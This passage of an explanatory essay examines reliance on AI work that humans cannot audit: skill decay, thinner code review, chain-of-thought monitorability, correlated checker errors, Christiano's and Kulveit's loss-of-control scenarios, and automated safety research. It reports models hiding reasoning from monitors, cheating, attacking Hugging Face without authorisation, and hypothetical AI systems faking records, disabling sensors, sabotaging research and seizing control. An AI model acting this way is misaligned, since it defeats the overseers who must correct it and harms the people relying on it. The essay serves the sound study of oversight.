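People with no special training would detect about 13 per cent of the errors, so the staff with the best checker have kept very little of their advantage over them. Detection recovers because the organisation starts training as soon as the checker fails.

Gan and Gan use these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from any real organisation. They also assume that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. If a better checker produced evidence that only an expert could interpret, expertise could become more valuable, and the organisation might keep more of it.

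The manager's choice is sensible on average. Over a long simulation that includes periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent for the one with the weaker checker. But while the checker is not working, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 per cent, against 23.0 per cent for the other. The average is therefore a poor guide to which checker to choose if errors are more common or more harmful during failures. For example, a software update might disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time, or an attacker might wait for the checker to fail.

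A manager who pays for only part of the damage has even less reason to maintain skills. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm detects only 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent if it bore all the harm. For an organisation that has the best checker and bears all the harm, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during a failure would raise the overall cost by about 15 per cent. That increase is fairly small, but a manager who minimises expected cost will not pay it.

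Promising to train people after a failure does not solve the problem if training takes time. Suppose the organisation needs a capacity of 1, loses 10 per cent each period, and must wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts with exactly 1, it will have only about 0.73 by the fourth period. To have at least 1 throughout, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. In the main simulation, new training takes effect after only one period. That would be too optimistic for the water utility if its last experienced planner had retired and nobody was left to teach.

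### When is it harmless to lose a skill?

People have lost many skills by relying on machines, without much harm. Most adults do far less mental arithmetic than their grandparents did, and few are worse off. They can use the time they would have spent practising long division to learn something else, so an organisation that tried to preserve every old skill would waste a lot of effort.

Losing mental arithmetic is mostly harmless because a blank screen shows when a calculator is dead, and almost everyone has another one on their phone. People who no longer do long division still benefit from being able to estimate, because wrong answers usually come from pressing the wrong key, and a rough idea of the answer is often enough to spot them.

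Gan and Gan accept this argument for organisations. An organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if a second checker still works, or if it can delay its decision or suspend the service until help arrives. It can also lose the ability to do a task but still be able to check it. An engineer who can no longer write a maintenance schedule might still recognise a bad one, though Bainbridge worried that people learn to judge such work by doing it.

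Ship navigation shows how a skill that seems obsolete can become useful again. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. A crew can easily notice a jammed signal, but a false signal can make a receiver show the wrong position with no warning. Interference can also affect every receiver on the ship, so a spare may not help.

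The water utility could safely lose some of its planning skill if bad schedules caused obvious bursts and a neighbouring city could lend it a planner. With slow leaks, though, the engineers would not know that they needed help. And if neighbouring cities buy the same AI system, there may be no planner to borrow, because each city could reasonably let its own planners go, expecting to borrow one from another.

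## Does AI work itself become harder to audit?

Even if the water utility keeps all its planners and they stay in practice, they could find the AI's work harder to audit than before. The AI may produce more plans than they can read, or its reasoning may become harder to follow. They could ask a second AI to check the first, but the second may make the same mistakes. Most of the data on these changes comes from software companies, because they already use AI on a large scale.

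### What happened when one company doubled its output?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The target counted merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before they merge it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests written per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

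AI may have caused only part of the increase. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If a developer's output rose by 50 per cent while those colleagues' output rose by 20 per cent, the estimated effect of AI would be a 25 per cent increase (1.5/1.2). Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

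The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with reviewer comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, but the share with comments fell from 39% to about 21%.

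The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. When the same person wrote pull requests with and without AI in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9 per cent more human comments. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem with it, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and any damage to how easily the code can be maintained.

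### Do fewer comments mean worse review?

Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. To find AI-written code, they looked for traces that coding tools leave, such as a standard line in the description of a change. By the end of that period, 17 per cent of pull requests had such a trace, and the true share was probably higher because many tools leave none.

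They then counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of that level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46 per cent for the rest, though about 80 per cent of pull requests without AI traces still received a human review.

Part of this fall may come from the study's inclusion of automatically generated files in its line counts. A reviewer who writes two comments on a 500-line change has a rate of four per thousand lines. If the change also included 750 lines of generated files, the same two comments would give a rate of 1.6, although the review was just as good. Reviewers may also have less to say if an AI reviewer has already caught the simple mistakes or if the code is better. Bodkin and colleagues describe the decline only as "suggestive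 of reduced attention".

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Developers with little ownership of the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for purely human work. The lighter scrutiny of these developers' AI-assisted work is more worrying than a lower comment rate, because they probably knew less about the code and so needed a reviewer more.

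### Do AI researchers still read the code?

Some employees of AI companies say they no longer closely follow the work their models do. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, wrote that his colleagues are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Now, according to roon, they have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, to read what the first one produced. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

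Bodkin and colleagues, who collected these statements, also cite Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption. Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, places Anthropic on the third step, where automated systems review the work and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

A few public statements cannot show how common this is. Selsam was writing about the risks of AI, and people with ordinary working days have less reason to post about their work. Someone can also understand a program without reading every line, as the head of a large engineering team usually must. But the people making these statements are the best placed to notice the change, and roon describes not only a shortage of time but also an AI system that has taken over reading the code as well as writing it.

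### What can a chain of thought show?

A planner who cannot follow an AI's finished plan may still learn something from its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In the usual design, a language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers of calculation. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as text, which then becomes part of its input. A long enough calculation must therefore pass through the chain of thought, just as most people can work out 12 × 9 in their heads but need paper for 4,837 × 2,916.

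In the water case, the text might include the step "fewer patrols will record fewer faults". An engineer who read that could reject the schedule before any pipe leaked. Models that exploit flaws in a test have often written openly that they were doing so. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford, of the think tank AI Policy Network, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*).

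But a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for a new question and defended it with other reasons, almost never mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

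A model can use hints like these without writing anything down, so the experiments do not show that it could hide the reasoning behind a long, difficult plan. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks where a model must write out its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to. Monitoring is more reliable when the model must write out its reasoning, but even then the text may omit some of the relevant reasoning.

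### Is the reasoning becoming harder to read?

Korbak and about 40 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, that reward does nothing to keep its reasoning in readable English. If they reward reasoning that looks good, Goodhart's law applies, and the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. New designs may also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

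GPT-6 Astra uses such a design to some extent. According to Kahn, part of the model runs its calculations through the same layers several times without writing out the steps in between, which saves computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, replied to critics that the company cares deeply about monitoring. He and other OpenAI researchers said OpenAI had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stays readable. Several outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

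When it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what appears there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's full safety report, quoted by Gizmodo, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI has not shown that the new design caused the decrease, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for other reasons.

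Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, part of the improvement could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

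### How much does a second AI checker help?

If people cannot read all the work, they can ask several AI systems to check it. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of the errors in the city's schedules. The share of errors that get past both is

share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Errors that get past both | Out of 1,000 errors |
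|---|---|---|
| 10% (the checkers are independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
| 60% | 6% | 60 |
| 100% (their misses coincide) | 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the second checker adds nothing, although it is just as accurate as in the first.

Adding more checkers does not solve the problem if they all have the same blind spot. Suppose every checker misses the 5 per cent of errors that involve slow corrosion, because they all learned from records that rarely mention it. Each checker also misses about 5.3 per cent of the other errors, independently of the other checkers, so it misses about 10 per cent overall. Ten of these checkers together would miss 5 per cent of errors, whereas ten fully independent checkers with the same overall miss rate would miss one in ten billion.

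### How similar are AI models' mistakes?

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent. Suppose they actually match on 91 per cent. The usual correction divides the extra agreement by the most that was possible:

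(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. It found that leading models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, scoring 51 per cent to the Qwen model's 41 per cent. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to more similar models, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

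*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a collection of standard tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed on about 69 per cent of all questions, and on 24 per cent of those that at least one of them got wrong. These averages imply that a typical model was wrong on about 29 per cent of all questions, but on about 57 per cent of those the other model got wrong, so both were wrong about twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. This estimate is rough because it treats every pair as average.

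Two models can make the same error without sharing a blind spot, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, because two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. This could explain part of the trend Goel and colleagues found, since better models make fewer real mistakes, and answer-key mistakes would then make up a larger proportion of the errors they share.

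Newer measurements are mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. The models were often confident in these shared errors, but the sample was small and one of the main comparisons was not statistically significant. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, such as A or B, and it depended on one very small model.

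Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often real checkers fail together, because a shared preference for the letter A is irrelevant to checking a maintenance schedule. They may also understate it, because the same persuasive but mistaken plan could mislead both checkers. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that AI checkers are independent, but not to determine which row of the table applies to the city's two checkers.

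### Can AI make its own work easier to audit?

AI systems can also help people check work. They can summarise a long change, write tests for it, document how it works and answer an engineer's questions. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. At the software company, AI reviewers examined 84 per cent of pull requests, including many that no person would have had time to read. If the planners used AI this way, they might understand a schedule better than the old handmade ones, which often depended on one person's memory. As with the explanations in the maze experiments, this help is most useful when people can check it themselves.

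Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, has also advanced. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the calculation the researchers had traced. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams of investigators discovered it.

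These results are impressive, but they come from small or specially prepared problems. Explaining how a model did one addition is much easier than explaining why it put 4,000 maintenance jobs in a particular order. In mid-2025, Korbak and colleagues judged that reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents would require further breakthroughs.

### What has nobody measured?

Companies publish many figures on how much work AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI developer that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand that work. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people intervene, but a researcher may intervene only because a result looks wrong, without understanding the code that produced it.

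Independent researchers could test whether AI work is becoming harder to audit by planting known errors in it and asking equally skilled reviewers to find them within a fixed time. They would repeat the test for each new generation of models, both with and without AI assistance for the reviewers. If unassisted reviewers found a smaller share of the errors over time, the work itself would have become harder to check. If the share found by assisted reviewers held steady, AI assistance would be compensating for that added difficulty.

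The same test could measure how much a second AI checker adds. Suppose researchers plant 200 errors in the city's schedules and each of two checkers misses 20. If their misses were independent, about two errors would get past both. If 12 got past both, the second checker would be missing 60 per cent of what the first missed, and the city would know which row of the table applied.

Outside researchers could also run the same monitorability tests on models from different companies, instead of relying on each company's tests of its own models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy starting point, which is to have a language model rate whether a person could follow the chain of thought and whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. But the rating model may miss the same problems as the model it rates, so people would still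 have to check a sample of the ratings.

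## Could reliance on uncheckable AI lead to catastrophe?

If one water utility follows a bad schedule, it damages its pipes and harms its customers, but other cities can see the damage and help repair it. Reliance on uncheckable plans could end in catastrophe only if many institutions depended on such plans at once and were unable to stop. Paul Christiano has written two accounts of how that could happen. In both, people permanently lose the ability to decide how their society develops, and in the later one, machines may also kill them.

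### Christiano's first account: society gets what it measures

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes goals that people can pursue by trial and error from goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but they can't use trial and error to help him decide whether Alice would be good for society, because no quick result shows whether they succeeded. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources.

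The argument has seven premises.

1. Some goals produce quick, measurable results, and others do not.
2. Trial and error works well for measurable goals, but for the others people need to understand what they are doing.
3. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can try far more strategies than people can.
4. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue proxies, and those that hold back lose ground.
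5. As the optimisation gets stronger, the proxies come apart from what people want.
6. People correct the proxies at first, but the corrections become too complex for human reasoning, so people leave those to trial and error too.
7. By the time the harm is clear, people cannot take back control.

A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe might prevent crime for some years, but it might eventually find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints works better. Christiano doesn't expect a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and they could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

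The second part of the essay describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, since behaving well in training is a good way for such systems to gain it. They would stay useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating.

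The essay says little about why people could not reverse the gradual failure. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) suggests five reasons. Anyone who gave up AI while others kept it would fall behind. People who profit from the systems would lobby against restrictions. The good and bad effects would be hard to weigh, especially if every available measure was improving. Society might come to depend on the systems, and the systems might resist correction. Several of these resemble the reasons the Post Office and the Australian government kept relying on faulty systems, but here they would apply to a whole society.

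Clarke also looks for historical precedents. Farming arguably made people's lives worse, but it produced more food, and people who took it up lost the skills of hunting and gathering. In New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them. Trade with the British made Māori better off at first, but the British later took control through manipulation, confiscation and war. The New Zealand case is a good parallel only if AI systems develop aims of their own, as the British had. Farming is a better precedent for the gradual failure because nobody had to oppose a return to the old life, although the change took thousands of years and its effect on human welfare is disputed.

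### Christiano's second account: no trouble is ever reported

In 2021, Christiano published a more detailed story about a society that works hard to check its AI systems and still loses control. The argument behind it has six steps.

1. AI designs become too complex for people to judge. At first, AI systems help to run factories, write code and manage investments, and people can follow what they do. Later, engineers cannot tell what the robots in a factory are doing or why one design is better than another.
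2. People judge the designs by results instead. They can see that companies pay their shareholders, that products sell and that cities survive simulated wars.
3. Some of the results turn out to be false, and people improve the measures. One AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while false messages report that all is well. People respond by penalising fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and adding cameras and satellites.
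4. These patches work, so AI systems learn to avoid anything that people might later record as a problem.
5. The checking also becomes too complex to follow. Machines design and install the sensors. Some AI watchdogs always report a danger that they cannot explain in terms people understand, and others never report one, so people stop paying attention.
6. Controlling the records becomes the surest way to keep them clean. Machines disable sensors, seize data centres and feed in false good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

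For much of the story, people could still shut the machines down. They don't, because a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and because life is visibly improving.

The fourth step is the most important. The fictional city could put a pressure sensor on every main and penalise its AI system for any leak that a sensor or a later dig reveals. The schedules would improve, because preventing leaks would be the easiest way to avoid a penalty. An AI system whose only goal was clean records would behave just like one whose goal was sound pipes, as long as it could not control the records. If the city later let the same system design and maintain the sensors, the two kinds of system could behave very differently, and the city could not have told from the earlier years of good service which kind it had.

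Christiano expects a better outcome than the one in this story. He also expects the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people want) to be somewhat easier than in the story, and society to handle AI less competently. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those three scales. He imagined it taking about three years from the first strange changes, and expects people to have more time than that to solve the problem. He also doubted that society would be so organised, and thought open fraud and chaos might come much earlier.

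One reader asked why no AI inspector would expose the plot to earn a reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to look acceptable to people even after someone had pointed out every problem with it. It might depend on interactions between computer systems that no person could work out and that would cost too much to test. He named this assumption as one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. The assumption is demanding because a single inspector with evidence people could understand might be enough to stop the plan.

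### Would people notice and correct the bad measures?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to the 2019 essay in early 2021, arguing that people usually benefit from new technology and restrict its worst uses, and that a harm on this scale would attract unusually strong support for stopping it. Governments already regulate banks, hospitals and schools to prevent much smaller dangers. The largest technology companies have enough cash to survive without chasing every short-term gain. Ngo also doubted that politicians are under much pressure to optimise anything, since they often ignore economists' advice on how to raise national income.

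Pursuing the wrong measure can also make an organisation fail. A company that maximises this year's revenue may go bankrupt, and a rival that looks further ahead will take its customers. Christiano replied that money and survival are measurable too, and that successful firms are good at finding short-term measures that lead to them. His argument requires only that AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals, so that the organisations pursuing them control a growing share of resources. This could happen even if competition is no stronger than it is today.

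Clarke suggests that people might find it harder to notice bad measures in future because AI could make institutions harder to understand. Officers who manipulated figures in CompStat, the New York police department's system for tracking crime, were eventually caught, partly because people can question one another and follow how an institution works. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that researchers can inspect an AI model far more closely than a human brain, so replacing one employee with an AI system might not make an institution harder to understand. Clarke agreed that the worry applies better to AI systems that replace whole institutions.

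Earlier cases of reliance on faulty systems give some support to both sides. People ended Robodebt and the Horizon prosecutions, but only after years of harm, and doing so required lawyers, judges and engineers who could understand the fault once they saw the evidence. Ngo's optimism is reasonable while such people exist and have access to the evidence, but it is less convincing for a system whose faults nobody can find, which is the situation Christiano describes.

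### Would partly aligned AI fix the problem?

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the gradual stage could not last. If people had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as online manipulation. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Shulman therefore expected people either to keep control or to lose nearly all of it, or perhaps a world in which some countries had lost control to their AI systems and others had not.

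Christiano had already conceded part of this in the same discussion. He wrote that the gradual period "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, because he expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive shortly before extremely fast technological change. He had focused on the gradual period because he thought it was the last chance to prevent the catastrophe. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid one.

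A slow decline over decades would give people many chances to notice bad results, compare countries and change course. If the gradual stage lasted only a year or two, people might have little time to check outcomes, and they would not yet know whether a maintenance schedule adopted at the start had protected the pipes.

Another commenter objected to Shulman's optimistic extreme, arguing that a partly aligned AI system asked to solve alignment might also aim at the wrong thing, such as producing research that impresses its readers but doesn't work. People could avoid this if they could check the research, but then supervising the AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. The commenter thought AI could still bootstrap its way to safety if each system were slightly smarter than people and helped to align the next, but called this a big assumption. Whether the middle stage ends well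 therefore depends largely on whether people can check AI-written safety research.

### Does the argument need AI systems that seek power?

Bad measures alone may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ngo pointed out that several of Christiano's examples require a lot of planning. An AI system would have to predict police investigations months ahead to extort money without being caught, and deal with surveys, journalists and researchers to hide the true crime rate. Ngo argued that a system that could do this would understand the world well enough to follow a vague instruction such as "make the city safer". If it pursued the measure anyway and resisted correction, the danger would come from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, which is a more familiar worry.

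Christiano replied that he had never meant to describe narrow or simple systems, and Ngo later added a note saying he had misread the argument. Christiano thinks the AI systems in both parts of the essay may understand very well what they are doing, but people work by trial and error because they choose between systems by looking at measured results.

They still disagreed about what such systems would learn. Developers can train an AI system on tasks that take days, where they can measure success, and then use it for plans that take years. The system might carry over the intended goal, as a new employee can apply a general instruction to an unfamiliar job, or it might carry over the measured goal and pursue high scores over a longer period. Ngo saw little reason to expect a strong bias towards the measured goal. Christiano thought many plausible ways of learning would produce one, but he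 called it an open empirical question whether training on short tasks carries over to long ones at all.

Tobias Baumann, who studies risks from AI, asked why this should be worse than what already happens in companies and governments, which also pursue what they can measure. Christiano answered that current machine learning methods mostly try many things and do more of what works, though he agreed that advanced AI does not have to work this way. Ngo similarly compared AI to engines, which far exceeded human strength without taking control of society. Christiano replied that people can use an engine equally well for any long-term purpose, whereas automated reasoning may serve some purposes much better than others.

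Ngo's objection is strongest against the claim that people could not take back control. The Horizon software did enormous harm, but the resistance to correcting it came from the Post Office, which hired lawyers and hid Horizon's logs. Courts and journalists eventually defeated the Post Office. A loss of control would be permanent only if AI systems resisted correction or people depended on them too heavily to stop using them.

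### Could people lose control even if every plan were checkable?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the second possibility in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AI systems could do all of this more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people want. Voters would still have a legal right to choose a government, but going on strike or refusing to fight would no longer help them defend it.

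Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it, and none requires an AI system to deceive anyone or seek power. Companies replace staff with AI to cut costs. A government then depends more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from wages, so it listens to those companies more closely. The AI companies use that influence to get rules that favour further automation.

| Premise | Christiano, 2019 (first part) | Christiano, 2021 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
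|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues measurable goals better than others | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| People cannot assess what AI systems do | Needed | Needed | Makes matters worse |
| Competition makes it costly to stop | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI systems work against people | In the later stages | At the end | Not needed |
| People cannot regain control | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Even if the fictional city's engineers could understand every line of the AI schedule, they might still lose their jobs to it, and so lose their influence over how the city treats its poorer districts. Making AI plans easier to check would weaken both of Christiano's arguments but leave most of this one intact.

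Ngo's essay, written four years before the paper, contains a possible objection to it. He argued that powerless groups have often gained rights because elites and the public came to see their treatment as wrong, even when reform was expensive. Britain, for example, paid heavily to end the slave trade. If moral pressure can work without bargaining power, people might keep their rights after their labour has lost its value. But enslaved people also rebelled, and workers in many countries won the vote partly through strikes and the threat of unrest, so this history doesn't show that moral concern alone would be enough.

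### Why is AI-written safety research the most urgent case?

Both of Christiano's accounts describe a future economy, but a smaller version of the problem could arise much sooner inside AI companies. Anthropic already reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development. If AI systems also do much of the safety research, a company might rely on results its staff cannot check when deciding whether its next, more powerful system is safe to release.

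The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in a 2025 essay and still concluded that companies should try hard to automate safety research, because safety will fall behind if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while slow and scarce human researchers do all the safety work. He proposes first building AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be easier than making a vastly superhuman system safe, and those systems could then help with the harder task.

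How well people can evaluate the research depends on its type.

| Type of research | How people evaluate it | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a clear measure improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on coding tests |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Identifying a danger that nobody can test for yet |

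Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental safety research, because scientists in many fields have a good record of agreeing on results. Experiments on AI models are also quick, and researchers can examine and change a model's internal workings far more easily than neuroscientists can a brain's. He is much less confident about conceptual research, because philosophers and forecasters often disagree for decades and rarely learn the right answer before they have to judge the work.

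A clear measure can mislead too. In one experiment he cites, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it. An automated researcher told to reduce the number of bad intentions in the text could have reported this as a success.

Research on supervising stronger AI systems has a more useful measure. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities this recovered:

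share recovered = (strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

Suppose the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 90 per cent when it learns from correct answers and 81 per cent when it learns from the weak model's answers. The share recovered is then 21/30, or 0.7. An AI system that invented a training method with a higher share would have made real progress on those tasks. But researchers can calculate the share only when they have the correct answers. They cannot conclude from a high share that the method also works on questions no person can answer, or on a model that deliberately behaves differently when nobody can check it. If the AI system tried thousands of methods on the same test, the best result would also be partly luck.

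### Can people trust research that they cannot judge directly?

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating whoever or whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can ask about the authors' reputations and the peer review. People usually rely on both kinds of evaluation with human colleagues. A manager whose checks catch only honest mistakes can still trust an employee's code if there is good reason to think the employee isn't hiding bugs. People often lack such evidence about an AI system.

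Other AI systems can help evaluate the work, for instance by splitting it into small questions or by debating its weak points in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this is always enough. A large team of ordinary online workers would probably struggle to assess new research in string theory, even with AI systems arguing both sides.

Another method is to study how an AI system behaves as its work gets harder to check. Suppose researchers can check answers to physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and see whether it does honest, accurate work at level 2. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do the same at level 3. This evidence is weak if the system is scheming, meaning that it deliberately misleads people to gain power, because it might behave well only at the levels they can check. A scheming system could also sabotage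 its research or withhold its best ideas.

A safety case, the document a company most needs, is partly conceptual. It has to combine many experiments into one judgement about whether a new system could cause a disaster, and nobody can test the disaster itself. Carlsmith points out that developers can try again if a mistake ruins an ordinary training run, but they might not get a second chance after a flawed safety case.

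The risk can also build up as companies release one system after another. Suppose 10 per cent of AI-written safety cases have a critical flaw, and reviewers approve all the sound ones and 30 per cent of the flawed ones. Out of 100 cases, they approve 90 sound ones and 3 flawed ones, so about 3.2 per cent of approved cases are flawed. If ten successive systems each depend on such a case, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one approved case is flawed is

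1 − (90/93)¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

These figures are invented, and a system with a flawed safety case may still be safe. But the errors might not be independent. If the first approved system is untrustworthy and helps write the second safety case, that case is more likely to be flawed.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve the checking. Automated researchers could run thousands of tests of debate and similar methods in fields where the answers are known. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

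This is a practical version of Shulman's claim that people would use partly aligned AI to fix the problem, and it is more persuasive because it starts with work that people can check. It also requires enough time. Carlsmith considers it quite possible that companies will spend too little time, money and computing power on safety research even if the AI systems can do it well. Commercial pressure may help in one respect, since companies that want AI to do biology or business planning also need ways to evaluate work that is hard to judge. But they may solve that problem only after building much more dangerous systems.

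### How do experts rank overreliance?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks, including overreliance and unsafe use, over the five years to 2030.

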